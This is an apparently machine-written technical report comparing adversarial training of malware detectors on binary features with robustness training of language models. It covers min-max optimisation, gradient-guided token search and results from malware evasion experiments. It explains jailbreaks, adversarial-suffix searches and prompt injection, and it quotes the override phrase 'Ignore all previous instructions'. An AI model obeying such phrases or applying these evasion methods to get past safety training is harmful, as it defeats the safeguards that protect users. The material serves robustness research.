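# Adversarial training of malware detectors on discrete features as a precedent for language model robustness

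## What is adversarial training, and why compare malware detectors with language models?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, a search procedure alters the model's inputs to make it fail, and the model then trains on the altered inputs, labeled with the correct answers. As the model changes, the search runs again on the new version. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, then applied it to malware detectors and later to large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

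Images are easier to work with in one respect, because a pixel can become slightly brighter and researchers can use calculus to find the small change that hurts the model most. Programs and sentences can't change by such small amounts. A program either imports a given system function or doesn't, and a sentence contains one word or another. Malware researchers faced this problem several years before anyone tried to harden a chatbot, which is why this report compares malware detectors with language models.

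### What a malware detector reads

A static malware detector examines a program file without running it. It extracts a list of facts about the file, called features, and a classifier uses them to decide whether the file is malware. In the simplest design, each feature records the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether the program imports a particular operating system function. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, counted 22,761 different Windows functions across their collection of programs, so each program became a row of 22,761 zeros and ones. Android apps give longer rows with a smaller share of ones. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, used 545,333 possible features, of which the average app had 48.

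An attacker wants the detector to classify a piece of malware as benign, but the malware must still work. Changing a feature from 1 to 0 means removing something the program may need. Ransomware, for example, no longer works without the function that encrypts files. Changing a 0 to a 1, called a feature addition, is much safer because a program can import a function and never call it, which changes the detector's input but not the program's behaviour. Grosse and colleagues therefore allowed only additions, at most 20 per app, and only in the manifest, the file where an Android app declares its permissions and components. Each addition takes one line. Even under these limits, they got roughly 60% to 80% of malicious apps past most of their neural networks.

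These safer additions still have drawbacks. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that a simple check for unused permissions could remove such manifest entries. More convincing additions need real code. A new function call, for example, needs valid parameters and its own imports, which switch on further features the attacker did not choose. The vector an attacker wants may therefore differ from the file the attacker can build. Malware researchers call the set of possible vectors the feature space and the set of actual files the problem space.

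### Tokens, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. After that, the computation is continuous, much as it is for an image. But a user can only supply tokens, and almost none of the points in the embedding space correspond to a token.

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. People write some jailbreaks by hand, using role-play or persuasion, and automatic searches produce others by appending a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to the request. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data the model is processing, such as a web page it has to summarise, so that the model follows whoever wrote the page instead of its user. The term also covers overriding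 instructions that the user types directly. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the lack of a boundary between the developer's instructions and the user's text, which reach the model as one string. They report that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override the developer's instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

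### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that both fields now use:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\ \right]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer, and *θ* is the model's adjustable numbers. The loss *L* grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker may add any change *δ* from the set *S* to the input, and the resulting inputs form the perturbation set. The inner step, called the inner maximization, searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer step adjusts *θ* to reduce the average of these worst losses over the data distribution 𝒟.

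In practice, the training program alternates between the two steps. It takes a small batch of examples, searches for a version of each that the model handles badly, and adjusts the model to handle those versions better. It then repeats the search on the next batch, using the adjusted model. Danskin's theorem justifies this method for smooth losses, because if the search finds the worst version of each example, the gradient computed on those versions gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss.

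The formula is attractive because a small inner maximum for an input guarantees that no permitted change to that input can fool the model. But this guarantee covers only the changes in *S*, and it depends on the true maximum, whereas training uses the highest loss the search found. A weak search can miss the changes that fool the model, so the loss is low and the model looks robust when it isn't.

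For images, Mądry and colleagues had decent evidence on the second point. Their search, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their hardened models kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on a harder set of small photographs. Those experiments don't show that zeros and ones, or tokens, are as easy to search.

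Applying the formula to malware mostly means redefining *S* so that the attacker may produce any vector that keeps every existing 1. A program with features (1,0,0) has four permitted versions: itself, (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). In general, a program that lacks *n* features has 2ⁿ permitted versions. Al-Dujaili and colleagues applied the inner search only to malicious programs, reasoning that developers of legitimate software don't want it flagged.

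Adversarial training needs a larger adjustment for language models. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same formula but changes the attacker's aim. Someone attacking a chatbot wants a particular harmful reply, whereas any wrong answer is often enough for an attacker on an image classifier. The inner step therefore searches for the change that makes the harmful reply most likely, and the outer step trains the model towards a refusal and away from that reply. Training still alternates between the two steps, but they no longer raise and lower the same loss.

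### Adversarial retraining

A simpler procedure is often called adversarial retraining. Developers train a model in the ordinary way, attack it, add the altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels, and train it further. The added examples show the old model's weaknesses, but further training changes the model, and nobody has searched the new version for weaknesses.

Grosse and colleagues tried this in 2016 with a single round and got mixed results. With 250 crafted samples, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 68% against one of their networks but rose as high as 79% against two others, which smaller batches had helped. They suggested generating fresh samples continuously as a next step. Al-Dujaili and colleagues later did so, and noted that earlier malware studies had only retrained. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi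 and colleagues, 2024) lists several later malware papers that also stopped at retraining. Language model research has the same division. Xhonneux and colleagues classify fine-tuning on a collected dataset of attack prompts as data augmentation, because the attacks do not adapt to the model as it trains.

### How researchers measure robustness

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model fails. Malware papers usually call it the evasion rate. For language models, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it as

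$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where the *xᵢ* are *N* attack prompts, *f(xᵢ)* is the model's reply, and *c* is a separate classifier that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the harmful behaviour *y* and 0 if it doesn't.

A malware detector has clearly failed when it labels malware "benign", but a chatbot's reply needs a separate judge to decide whether it counts as a failure, and the conditions of judging affect the measured success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the generated reply could change that rate by up to 30% under the string-matching tests used in earlier papers. Malware papers also differ in which files they count. Grosse and colleagues counted only malware that the detector had caught before the attack, whereas Al-Dujaili and colleagues included files that it would have missed anyway, so unaltered malware "evades" their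 ordinary model 8.1% of the time. Rates can therefore be compared well within one paper, but only roughly across papers, and especially across the two fields.

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model gets right. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. A more robust malware detector may flag more harmless programs as malicious, and a more robust chatbot may refuse more harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues tested for such refusals with 40 harmless requests phrased in the same grammatical style as harmful ones.

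An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume white-box access, as NIST explains, to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs.

### The two problems side by side

| | Malware detector | Language model |
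|---|---|---|
| Input | A vector of 0s and 1s, one per feature | A sequence of tokens |
| Allowed change | Feature addition: some 0s become 1s | Token edit: replacing, inserting or appending tokens |
| What must be preserved | The program still runs and still does its harm | The meaning of the text or, for a jailbreak, the harmful request |
| What counts as failure | The detector labels malware as benign | The model gives content it should refuse, or obeys a planted instruction |

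Pierazzi and colleagues made a much larger comparison of this kind, covering attacks on images, audio, text, PDF files and programs. For each, they recorded which changes the attacker could make, what had to stay the same, whether the result would look plausible to a person, and whether it would survive automatic clean-up. Text was closer to images than software was. Converting text to embeddings is not reversible, but it is differentiable, so an attacker can at least use gradients to find which words matter. Converting a program file to features is neither reversible nor differentiable.

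Their text example was a classifier attacked with misspellings and synonyms that must preserve the text's meaning for a human reader. A jailbreak suffix can be gibberish as long as the model answers the request, so in this respect it is more like an unused import than a synonym. Other jailbreaks fit the scheme less well. Mazeika and colleagues warn that training a language model against automated attacks "differs in important ways" from training against small perturbations. In their set-up, the attacker designs prompts to elicit a behaviour, and there may be no original input that the prompts must resemble.

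### In what sense malware is a precedent

Malware detection is an earlier case of the same problem, but the language model work descends from it only to a small extent. The attacks began in security. According to NIST's history, researchers fooled spam filters, which are text classifiers, in 2004, well before the 2013 work that used gradients to fool neural networks. The strong defence came from research on images. Mądry and colleagues mention malware detection in their opening lines as one reason to care about robustness, but they ran their experiments on images and trace their training objective to earlier work on robust optimization, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In January 2018 Al-Dujaili and colleagues adapted the objective to 0/1 vectors, explicitly crediting Mądry and colleagues, and trained detectors that resisted some attacks far better than others. Six years later,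 Xhonneux and colleagues also took the objective from Mądry and colleagues for their work on language models, and their review of earlier research mentions no work on malware detectors.

A few papers do connect malware detection with text models. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) present a single mathematical framework for attacks on discrete inputs and list document classification and malware detection as applications, though they ran experiments only on text. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) reviews attacks in both areas and finds that both use hill climbing, gradient-guided choice and evolutionary algorithms. The formal framework of Pierazzi and colleagues also covers both, and *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial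 Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) studies them together. These papers mostly connect the two through attacks, and the text models are mostly classifiers that predate chatbots.

Recent writing on chatbot safety draws on computer security more generally. Williams-King and colleagues take their lessons from memory corruption and from zero-day exploits, which are attacks the defender has never seen. They mention malware because some of it behaves well when it detects a test environment, and a model might do the same. *Preventing Jailbreak Prompts as Malicious Tools for Cybercriminals* (2024) argues that defences must keep adapting to new prompts as they do to new malware, a point that applies to most of security. Two papers on detecting jailbreaks make more specific connections. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) cites work on continuously updating Android malware detectors, and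 *Beyond AUROC* (2026) cites malware research on biased evaluation and on data that drifts over time. Both draw on malware research for testing and updating detectors, not for adversarial training. NIST's taxonomy also separates the subjects. According to the OECD's summary, it lists evasion under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI.

Malware and language model researchers both started from work on images but then worked largely separately. A difficulty that turns up in both fields is therefore more likely to come from discrete inputs or from the min-max method itself. If language model researchers had copied their methods from malware detection, shared failures might only mean that they had copied the mistakes too.

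## Why is the worst-case input hard to find when inputs are discrete?

Software can compute the derivative of a neural network's loss with respect to any feature, even a discrete one. The network multiplies its inputs by weights, and the arithmetic works just as well when a feature equals 0.3 as when it equals 0 or 1. Researchers call this treatment of discrete inputs as real numbers a continuous relaxation. Yet a common explanation for why the worst-case input is hard to find is that discrete inputs have no gradients, or none worth using. For instance, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) write in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* that for discrete structures gradient-based methods "are no longer applicable", which is too strong.

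A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, such as moving a feature from 0 to 0.001, but the attacker has to change it to 1.

### Estimating the effect of one change

Suppose an attacker changes the input *x* by adding a vector *v*. If the loss *L* is smooth, its new value is

$$L(x+v) = L(x) + \nabla L(x)^{\top} v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} H v + \dots$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. The first-order estimate keeps the gradient term and drops everything after it. For a feature addition, *v* has a 1 in position *j* and zeros elsewhere, so the estimated change in the loss is just ∂L/∂xⱼ. One backward pass through the network gives this number for every feature at once.

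Tokens need one more step. Write the token at position *i* as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary item, holding a 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all the others. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the same result as looking the embedding up, and as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, point out, a multiplication has a derivative where a lookup does not. Swapping token *a* for token *b* subtracts 1 from one entry and adds 1 to another, so

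$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} = (e_b - e_a)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

where *eₐ* and *e_b* are the two embeddings. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced this estimate for swapping single characters. Without it, an attacker has to run the classifier once for every possible character at every position.

The estimate ignores two things, which are easiest to see when the attacker adds two features *j* and *k* together. Up to second order, the true change is

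$$g_j + g_k + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{jj} + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{kk} + H_{jk}$$

where *g* is the gradient. The estimate is only *gⱼ + gₖ*. The terms with a repeated index measure how the loss bends on the way from 0 to 1, and *Hⱼₖ* measures the interaction, meaning the extra effect of having both features present.

Because the network is nonlinear, the gradient can give a wrong estimate even for one flip. Many networks contain units, called ReLUs, that output zero until their input passes a threshold. A unit that computes max(0, *x* − 0.5) has slope zero at *x* = 0, so the estimated effect of flipping *x* to 1 is zero, but the flip raises the output to 0.5.

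Lei and colleagues compared ways of choosing word replacements to attack the same text classifier. On Yelp reviews, with up to 20% of the words open to change, choosing by the gradient estimate alone succeeded 9.1% of the time. A greedy search that ran the classifier on each candidate succeeded 45.0% of the time but took about seven times as long. On spam, the success rates were 3.4% and 24.9%. Their own method uses the gradient only to pick five words, then runs the classifier on combinations of replacements for those words. It succeeded 55.9% of the time on Yelp and 45.3% on spam. Trying replacements together can catch interactions between them. Lei and colleagues also attribute part of their method's lead to random noise in this classifier, which hid the small effect of changing one word at a time.

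The gradient is decent for shortlisting candidate changes but poor for choosing among them. Greedy coordinate gradient, a widely used token search against chatbots, also uses the gradient only to make a shortlist, then chooses by the model's true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction of it that takes little compute, on the grounds that the true loss still determines which token is chosen.

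Part of the error arises because a first-order estimate is most accurate close to the starting point, and the embeddings of two tokens, even synonyms, may be far apart. *GlitchMiner* (2024) therefore restricts its token search to a small neighbourhood. This isn't possible for a yes/no feature, which can only switch between 0 and 1.

### The number of possible inputs

If estimates are unreliable, the attacker could in principle try everything. Take the 22,761 Windows functions that Al-Dujaili and colleagues used as features and a program that imports 100 of them. The attacker may add any combination of the other 22,661, so the number of permitted versions is

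$$2^{22{,}661} \approx 4 \times 10^{6{,}821}$$

Capping the number of changes still leaves too many inputs to check. Grosse and colleagues allowed at most 20 additions to an Android app, which leaves about 5 × 10⁶⁸ possible versions. For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker who controls 20 tokens can write 32,000²⁰ strings, or about 10⁹⁰. Checking each change on its own is feasible, with 22,661 possible additions to the app and about 640,000 possible token swaps for the language model, so most searches make one change at a time.

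The difficulty of a search depends on whether the loss has structure the search can exploit, not just on the number of possible inputs. The permitted changes to an image form a continuous range with infinitely many points, yet gradient methods work well there. But no such structure is common to all classifiers. Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best attack is NP-hard even for some convex classifiers. Their proof encodes the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. Each word stands for one number, which counts toward a total unless the attacker replaces the word, and the classifier's score depends on how close the total is to the target. An attacker who could always find the best edits quickly could therefore solve any subset-sum problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do. The result concerns the worst classifiers, and finding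 the best attack on a particular detector may be much easier.

Researchers usually can't measure how often a search misses the best input, because nobody knows what the best input is. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, studied a task where the answer is known. They fed a model a hidden string of random tokens, recorded the scores it gave to possible next tokens, and searched for the string that would reproduce those scores. Their method searches over a continuous relaxation and checks the nearest real tokens as it goes. On a model with 33 million parameters, it recovered every string of up to three tokens, 86.7% of seven-token strings and 13.6% of ten-token strings. On a model with 3 billion parameters, it recovered none of the ten-token strings. Averaged over lengths one to ten, the small-model result was still about four times better than the next-best method's.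 Jailbreaking is easier than this task, because many different suffixes may work, while only one string counts as a recovery. Even so, a good search missed the best input most of the time at ten tokens, half the length of the suffix above.

### Two additions that only work together

A very small detector is enough to show how a search fails. Let *x₂* and *x₃* be two features that a piece of malware lacks, and let the detector compute

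$$s = 2 + x_2 + x_3 - 4x_2x_3$$

and flag the program as malware if *s* is above 1. The attacker may add either feature, both or neither.

| *x₂* | *x₃* | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | malware |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | malware |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | malware |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | benign |

A detector could learn something like this if each function alone were common in malware but the two together were typical of harmless installers.

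A search that accepts only improving steps stops at once and reports no attack, because each addition on its own raises the score from 2 to 3. Enumeration tries all four versions and finds that the one with both additions evades the detector.

The gradient at the starting point does not help find the worst-case input. Both derivatives equal 1, so the first-order estimate is that adding both features raises the score by 2, to 4. The true score is 0, because the estimate leaves out the interaction term of −4.

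A continuous relaxation fails from the same starting point, because lowering the score would mean pushing both features below 0, which isn't allowed. But if the search starts with both features at 0.5, both slopes are −1 and it moves straight to (1,1), so random restarts are worth trying. A search that takes the best available step even when it raises the score would also succeed, because adding the other feature after *x₂* lowers the score by 3.

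These fixes look less promising with thousands of features than with two. With 22,661 absent features there are about 257 million pairs and two trillion triples, and nothing at the starting point shows which pair is worth a temporary setback. Restarts may also produce different results. Cardoso and colleagues searched for prompts that strongly activate chosen features inside a language model. They found that success depended strongly on the starting prompt, and that prompts optimized in parallel often ended with drastically different losses. Mądry and colleagues saw no such spread in their restarts on images, so we can't assume that their evidence that the search works carries over to discrete inputs.

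### Danskin's theorem

Finding the worst input is only half of adversarial training. The model must then learn from it, and here discreteness does much less damage.

Write the inner part of the min-max objective, the worst-case loss on one example, as

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)$$

where *S(x)* is the perturbation set. It isn't obvious how to differentiate this, because changing the model's parameters *θ* may also change which input is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives the answer. If a single input *x\** is the worst, then

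$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_{\theta} L(\theta, x^{*}, y)$$

In other words, training can treat *x\** as a fixed example and take an ordinary step on it.

If the perturbation set is finite and *x\** has a strictly higher loss than every other permitted input, *x\** will still have the highest loss after a small enough change to *θ*. The worst-case loss therefore equals the loss on *x\** for all parameters close to the current ones, so the two losses have the same gradient there.

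The theorem requires the loss to be smooth in *θ* and the perturbation set to be compact, a condition that any finite set meets. It does not require the loss to be smooth in the input, or the input to be a real number at all. It therefore covers 0/1 vectors and token strings as well as images, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues relied on it for malware. (ReLU networks break the smoothness condition at isolated points, which Mądry and colleagues expected to be harmless.)

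When several inputs tie for worst, the gradient at one of them may not give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, contradicting a claim by Mądry and colleagues that the gradient at any of the tied inputs gives such a direction. Cevher (2023), in *Lecture 11*, gives a counterexample in which the model has one parameter *θ*, the attacker chooses *δ* between −1 and 1, and the loss is *θδ*. The worst-case loss is therefore |*θ*|, and at *θ* = 0 every choice of *δ* ties. If the search returns *δ* = 1, the gradient is 1, so training moves *θ* below zero and the worst-case loss goes up. The same thing happens if the attacker can choose only −1 or 1.

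The correct version of the theorem takes all the tied inputs into account. Exact ties are probably rare, but training takes steps of finite size, so near-ties can cause a similar problem, where a step that fixes one bad input makes another worse. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) raises this problem for language models. It is unclear how much the problem matters. Cevher remarks that the failure doesn't seem to matter in practice. Latorre and colleagues designed a training method that avoids it, but found that the standard method still did better on one common type of network. They could not explain why.

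### What a weak search does to training

More seriously, Danskin's theorem applies to the true worst input, and the search usually returns something else. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem then does not strictly apply, but notes that training still generally works, at least against the type of change used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the training step can be misleading if the search falls well short of the worst input.

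Mądry and colleagues partly justify training on the input that the search found, even if it is not the worst case. If the attacker is confined to a smaller set in which that input is the worst, the theorem holds for that set, so training makes progress against this weaker attacker. This is fair, but the argument does not cover inputs outside the smaller set.

In the two-feature example, the search that accepts only improving steps returns the unaltered program, so the training step is the same as in ordinary training. The version that evades the detector, (1,1), never appears in the training data, however long training continues.

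The same search also makes the detector look more robust than it is. On the example program, the measured attack success rate would be 0%, when the correct rate is 100%.

Real experiments show gaps nearly as large:

- Mądry and colleagues trained two image networks against a cheap attack that takes a single gradient step. The networks scored 90.9% and 95.1% accuracy under that attack, which was higher than their accuracy on clean images. Under a search with seven steps, both scored 0.0%.
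- Kuleshov and colleagues tested a classifier of Yelp reviews that was right 94.7% of the time on clean text. Random word changes left it at 94.5%, which might suggest a very robust model. A greedy search for bad changes brought it down to 33.19%.

Another study, on text, used a weaker search in training than at test time. To make adversarial training fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed the gradient once per example and made all the highest-ranked character flips together, as if the flips didn't interact. At test time they used a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts and recomputes the gradient after each flip. Training cut the attack success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. They attribute the attacks that still succeeded mainly to the difference in strength between the two searches.

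The usual reason for accepting a weak search is limited compute, because adversarial training has to repeat the search throughout training. In the comparison by Xhonneux and colleagues, finding one training attack made of real tokens took about 128.5 times as much compute as finding one in the continuous embedding space.

### When the search is easy

If a detector's score is a weighted sum of the features, the features don't interact, so each addition changes the score by a fixed amount. An attacker who can make 20 additions sorts the absent features by weight and adds the 20 that lower the score most, skipping any that would raise it. This finds the exact worst case, even though the perturbation set is as large as before. The worst case is also known for monotone detectors, whose score never falls when a feature is added, because the attacker can do no better than leave the program unchanged.

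A weaker condition still gives a useful guarantee. Let *f(A)* be the best result an attacker can get by editing only positions in the set *A*. Allowing another position never hurts, since the attacker can ignore it. The function *f* is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that for any *A* contained in *B* and any position *i* outside *B*,

$$f(A\cup\{i\}) - f(A) \ \geq\ f(B\cup\{i\}) - f(B)$$

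Under this condition, a greedy search that adds the most valuable position *m* times gets at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible gain from *m* positions. At each step, adding all *m* positions in the best set would close the gap between the greedy search's gain so far and the best possible gain. By diminishing returns, at least one of those positions would close at least 1/*m* of the gap on its own, and the greedy search does at least as well because it adds the most valuable position. After *m* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*m*)ᵐ of its original size, which is below 1/*e*.

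Getting 63% of the best gain may not be enough to cross a detector's threshold. If the attacker needs to lower the score by 1 and the best attack lowers it by 1.5, the greedy attack is guaranteed to lower it by only about 0.95. The bound is more useful to a defender. If the greedy attack lowers the score by 0.5, no attack within the budget can lower it by more than about 0.79, so the program stays flagged.

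Lei and colleagues proved diminishing returns for two kinds of text classifier. The first is a simplified convolutional network, which applies filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's highest output. The proof requires that the windows don't overlap, the output weights aren't negative, and the attacker uses only replacements that don't lower any filter's response. The second is a recurrent network, which reads words in order and updates a hidden state. For this network, the proof requires that the hidden state is a single number, the relevant weights are positive, and the activation function is non-decreasing and concave, which rules out ReLU.

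The two-feature detector fails the condition. An attacker who can change only *x₂* or only *x₃* gains nothing, but one who can change both lowers the score by 2. Being able to change *x₃* therefore helps more when the attacker can also change *x₂*, which is the reverse of diminishing returns. The detector also breaks the convolutional network's rule about replacements, because adding either feature alone raises the score.

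The convolutional result also seems to be narrower than stated. The proof covers windows of one word, with the claim that wider windows work in essentially the same way. But if a filter has one window of two words and outputs max(0, *v₁* + *v₂* − 1), where each *v* is 0 before replacement and 1 after, then replacing either word alone gives 0 and replacing both gives 1. The returns therefore increase even though every stated condition holds. The argument does work if the attacker chooses whole windows and each window has one possible replacement.

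Most practical networks don't meet these conditions. The recurrent classifier that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments had 512 hidden units instead of one, so the 63% bound doesn't apply to it, and they had to test by experiment how well greedy search worked.

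## How were malware detectors trained against added features, and what did it achieve?

Al-Dujaili and colleagues developed SLEIPNIR, a method that trains a neural network to resist an attacker who may add any number of features but remove none. It treats training as a min-max problem.

SLEIPNIR works entirely in the feature space. The researchers altered feature vectors without building the matching programs. Later studies also trained on real executable files.

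### Data and training

The malicious programs came from VirusShare, a malware collection, and the benign ones from download sites. The researchers labeled them using VirusTotal, which scans each file with many antivirus products. They counted a program as benign if no product flagged it and as malicious if more than half did. This rule left out disputed files, so the task was probably easier than detecting malware in practice.

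The experiment used 19,000 malicious and 19,000 benign Windows programs. The researchers trained on 60% of them, used 20% to choose the final version of each network, and kept 20% for testing. Each network had 22,761 inputs, one per Windows function, and three hidden layers of 300 units each. Training ran through the data 150 times.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 16 programs. ALFA-group's *robust-adv-malware-detection* (2018), the code that the researchers released, uses eight malicious and eight benign ones.
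2. For each malicious program, search for additions that raise the current network's loss.
3. Replace the program with the version found, unless the original has a higher loss.
4. Leave the benign programs alone, and adjust the network once to lower the average loss on the whole batch.

For a batch of *s* programs, of which the first *r* are malicious, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{s}\left[\ \sum_{i=1}^{r}\ \max_{\bar{x}^{(i)}\in S(x^{(i)})} L(\theta, \bar{x}^{(i)}, 1)\ +\ \sum_{i=r+1}^{s} L(\theta, x^{(i)}, 0)\right]$$

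where 1 is the label for malware and 0 the label for benign programs. The network therefore trains on unaltered malware only when the search finds nothing worse. Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, rebuilt the method for Android apps and trained on both the original and the altered version.

### Four ways to search

The maximum in this formula is infeasible to compute exactly, so Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried four approximate searches. Each follows the gradient of the loss for 50 steps, starting from the unaltered program.

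A made-up program with five features shows how they differ. Its feature vector is (1,0,0,0,0), and the derivatives of the loss are (−0.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1). For simplicity, suppose these derivatives never change, except that the last one turns negative whenever the fifth feature is above 0.3.

The first search, gradient steps with fixed rounding, is a continuous relaxation. At each step, every feature moves by 0.02, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative, regardless of the derivative's size. After 50 steps, the second, third and fourth features have all reached 1, while the fifth has climbed to about 0.3 and stayed there. The search then rounds everything above 0.5 to 1 and everything else to 0. Finally, it restores any original feature lost along the way, which gives (1,1,1,1,0).

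Random rounding takes the same 50 steps but draws a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature. The fifth feature is at about 0.3, so it becomes 1 roughly 30% of the time. The result is usually (1,1,1,1,0) but sometimes (1,1,1,1,1), which means the same program can produce different training examples even if the network hasn't changed.

The other two searches use only valid vectors of zeros and ones. The many-bit search adds, at each step, every absent feature whose derivative is at least

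$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_x L\rVert_2}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where *m* is the number of features. This is the root mean square of the derivatives, about 0.46 in the example. The search adds the second and third features together, reaches (1,1,1,0,0) and makes no further changes. It returns the vector with the highest loss among those it visited.

The one-bit search changes only the most promising feature at each step. It adds the second feature, then the third, and then gets stuck because its options include removing features that are already present. Removing the first feature has an estimated gain of 0.2, while adding the fourth or fifth has an estimated gain of only 0.1. The search therefore removes the first feature, and the rule against removals puts it back. Since the vector hasn't changed, every later step repeats the same choice.

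For comparison, Al-Dujaili and colleagues also used the attack of Grosse and colleagues, called the outside attack below, and trained another network on it. At each step, the attack computes the derivative of the network's "benign" output with respect to each absent feature, then adds the feature with the largest derivative. The original Android version stopped when the app evaded detection or no derivative was positive. The SLEIPNIR version ran for 50 steps, could add any of the Windows functions, and kept the vector with the highest loss.

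### Results across attacks

Al-Dujaili and colleagues tested each network against every attack. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on 3,800 malicious test programs. The "No attack" column shows the percentage of unmodified malware that each network missed.

| Training | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Many-bit | One-bit | Outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
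| Ordinary | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Many-bit | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| One-bit | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Outside attack | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

Every network resisted the attack it was trained on. For the four SLEIPNIR searches, that attack raised the share of malware the network missed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

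Most of the networks did much worse against attacks they weren't trained on. The network trained on the one-bit attack missed 7.9% of the malware altered by that attack, but 99.5% of the malware altered by either rounding attack. The network trained on fixed rounding missed 6.4% under that attack and 99.2% under the outside attack. It even missed 21.1% under random rounding, which takes the same steps as fixed rounding and differs only in its thresholds.

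Random-rounding training was clearly the best method. Against it, the four SLEIPNIR attacks succeeded at most 7.0% of the time, and the outside attack succeeded 35.0% of the time. The training also raised the share of benign programs flagged as malware from 8.2% to 11.8%.

In their list of contributions, Al-Dujaili and colleagues call this network robust to the outside attack as well, but in their results section they say only that its attack success rates are relatively low. The second description is fairer because, although the 35.0% rate is far below the 99.7% for ordinary training, about 1,330 of the 3,800 malicious programs evaded detection, compared with about 217 without an attack. Training on the outside attack itself lowered the rate to 15.6%.

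### Why resistance to one attack did not carry over

Part of the explanation is how many features each attack can add. An attack that changes one bit per step can add at most 50 features in 50 steps. A rounding attack adds every absent feature whose value moves upwards in enough of the 50 steps, however little that feature affects the network. If a fifth of the absent features qualified, the rounding attack would add more than 4,000.

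Li and Li measured the size of such changes on Android apps with 10,000 features. Their closest equivalent to the rounding attacks changed an average of 2,772.87 features against an ordinary network, though it could also remove some features. Another attack, which changed one feature at a time, needed only 4.48 changes on average.

One-bit training therefore covers only vectors close to the original program, not those with thousands of additions. Fixed-rounding training has the opposite gap. Its altered examples may have thousands of additions, so the network can learn to recognise those and still miss malware with a few dozen well-chosen ones. Even fewer can be enough to evade detection. In the original Android experiments by Grosse and colleagues, which allowed up to 20 additions, the average was between 10 and 18, depending on the network.

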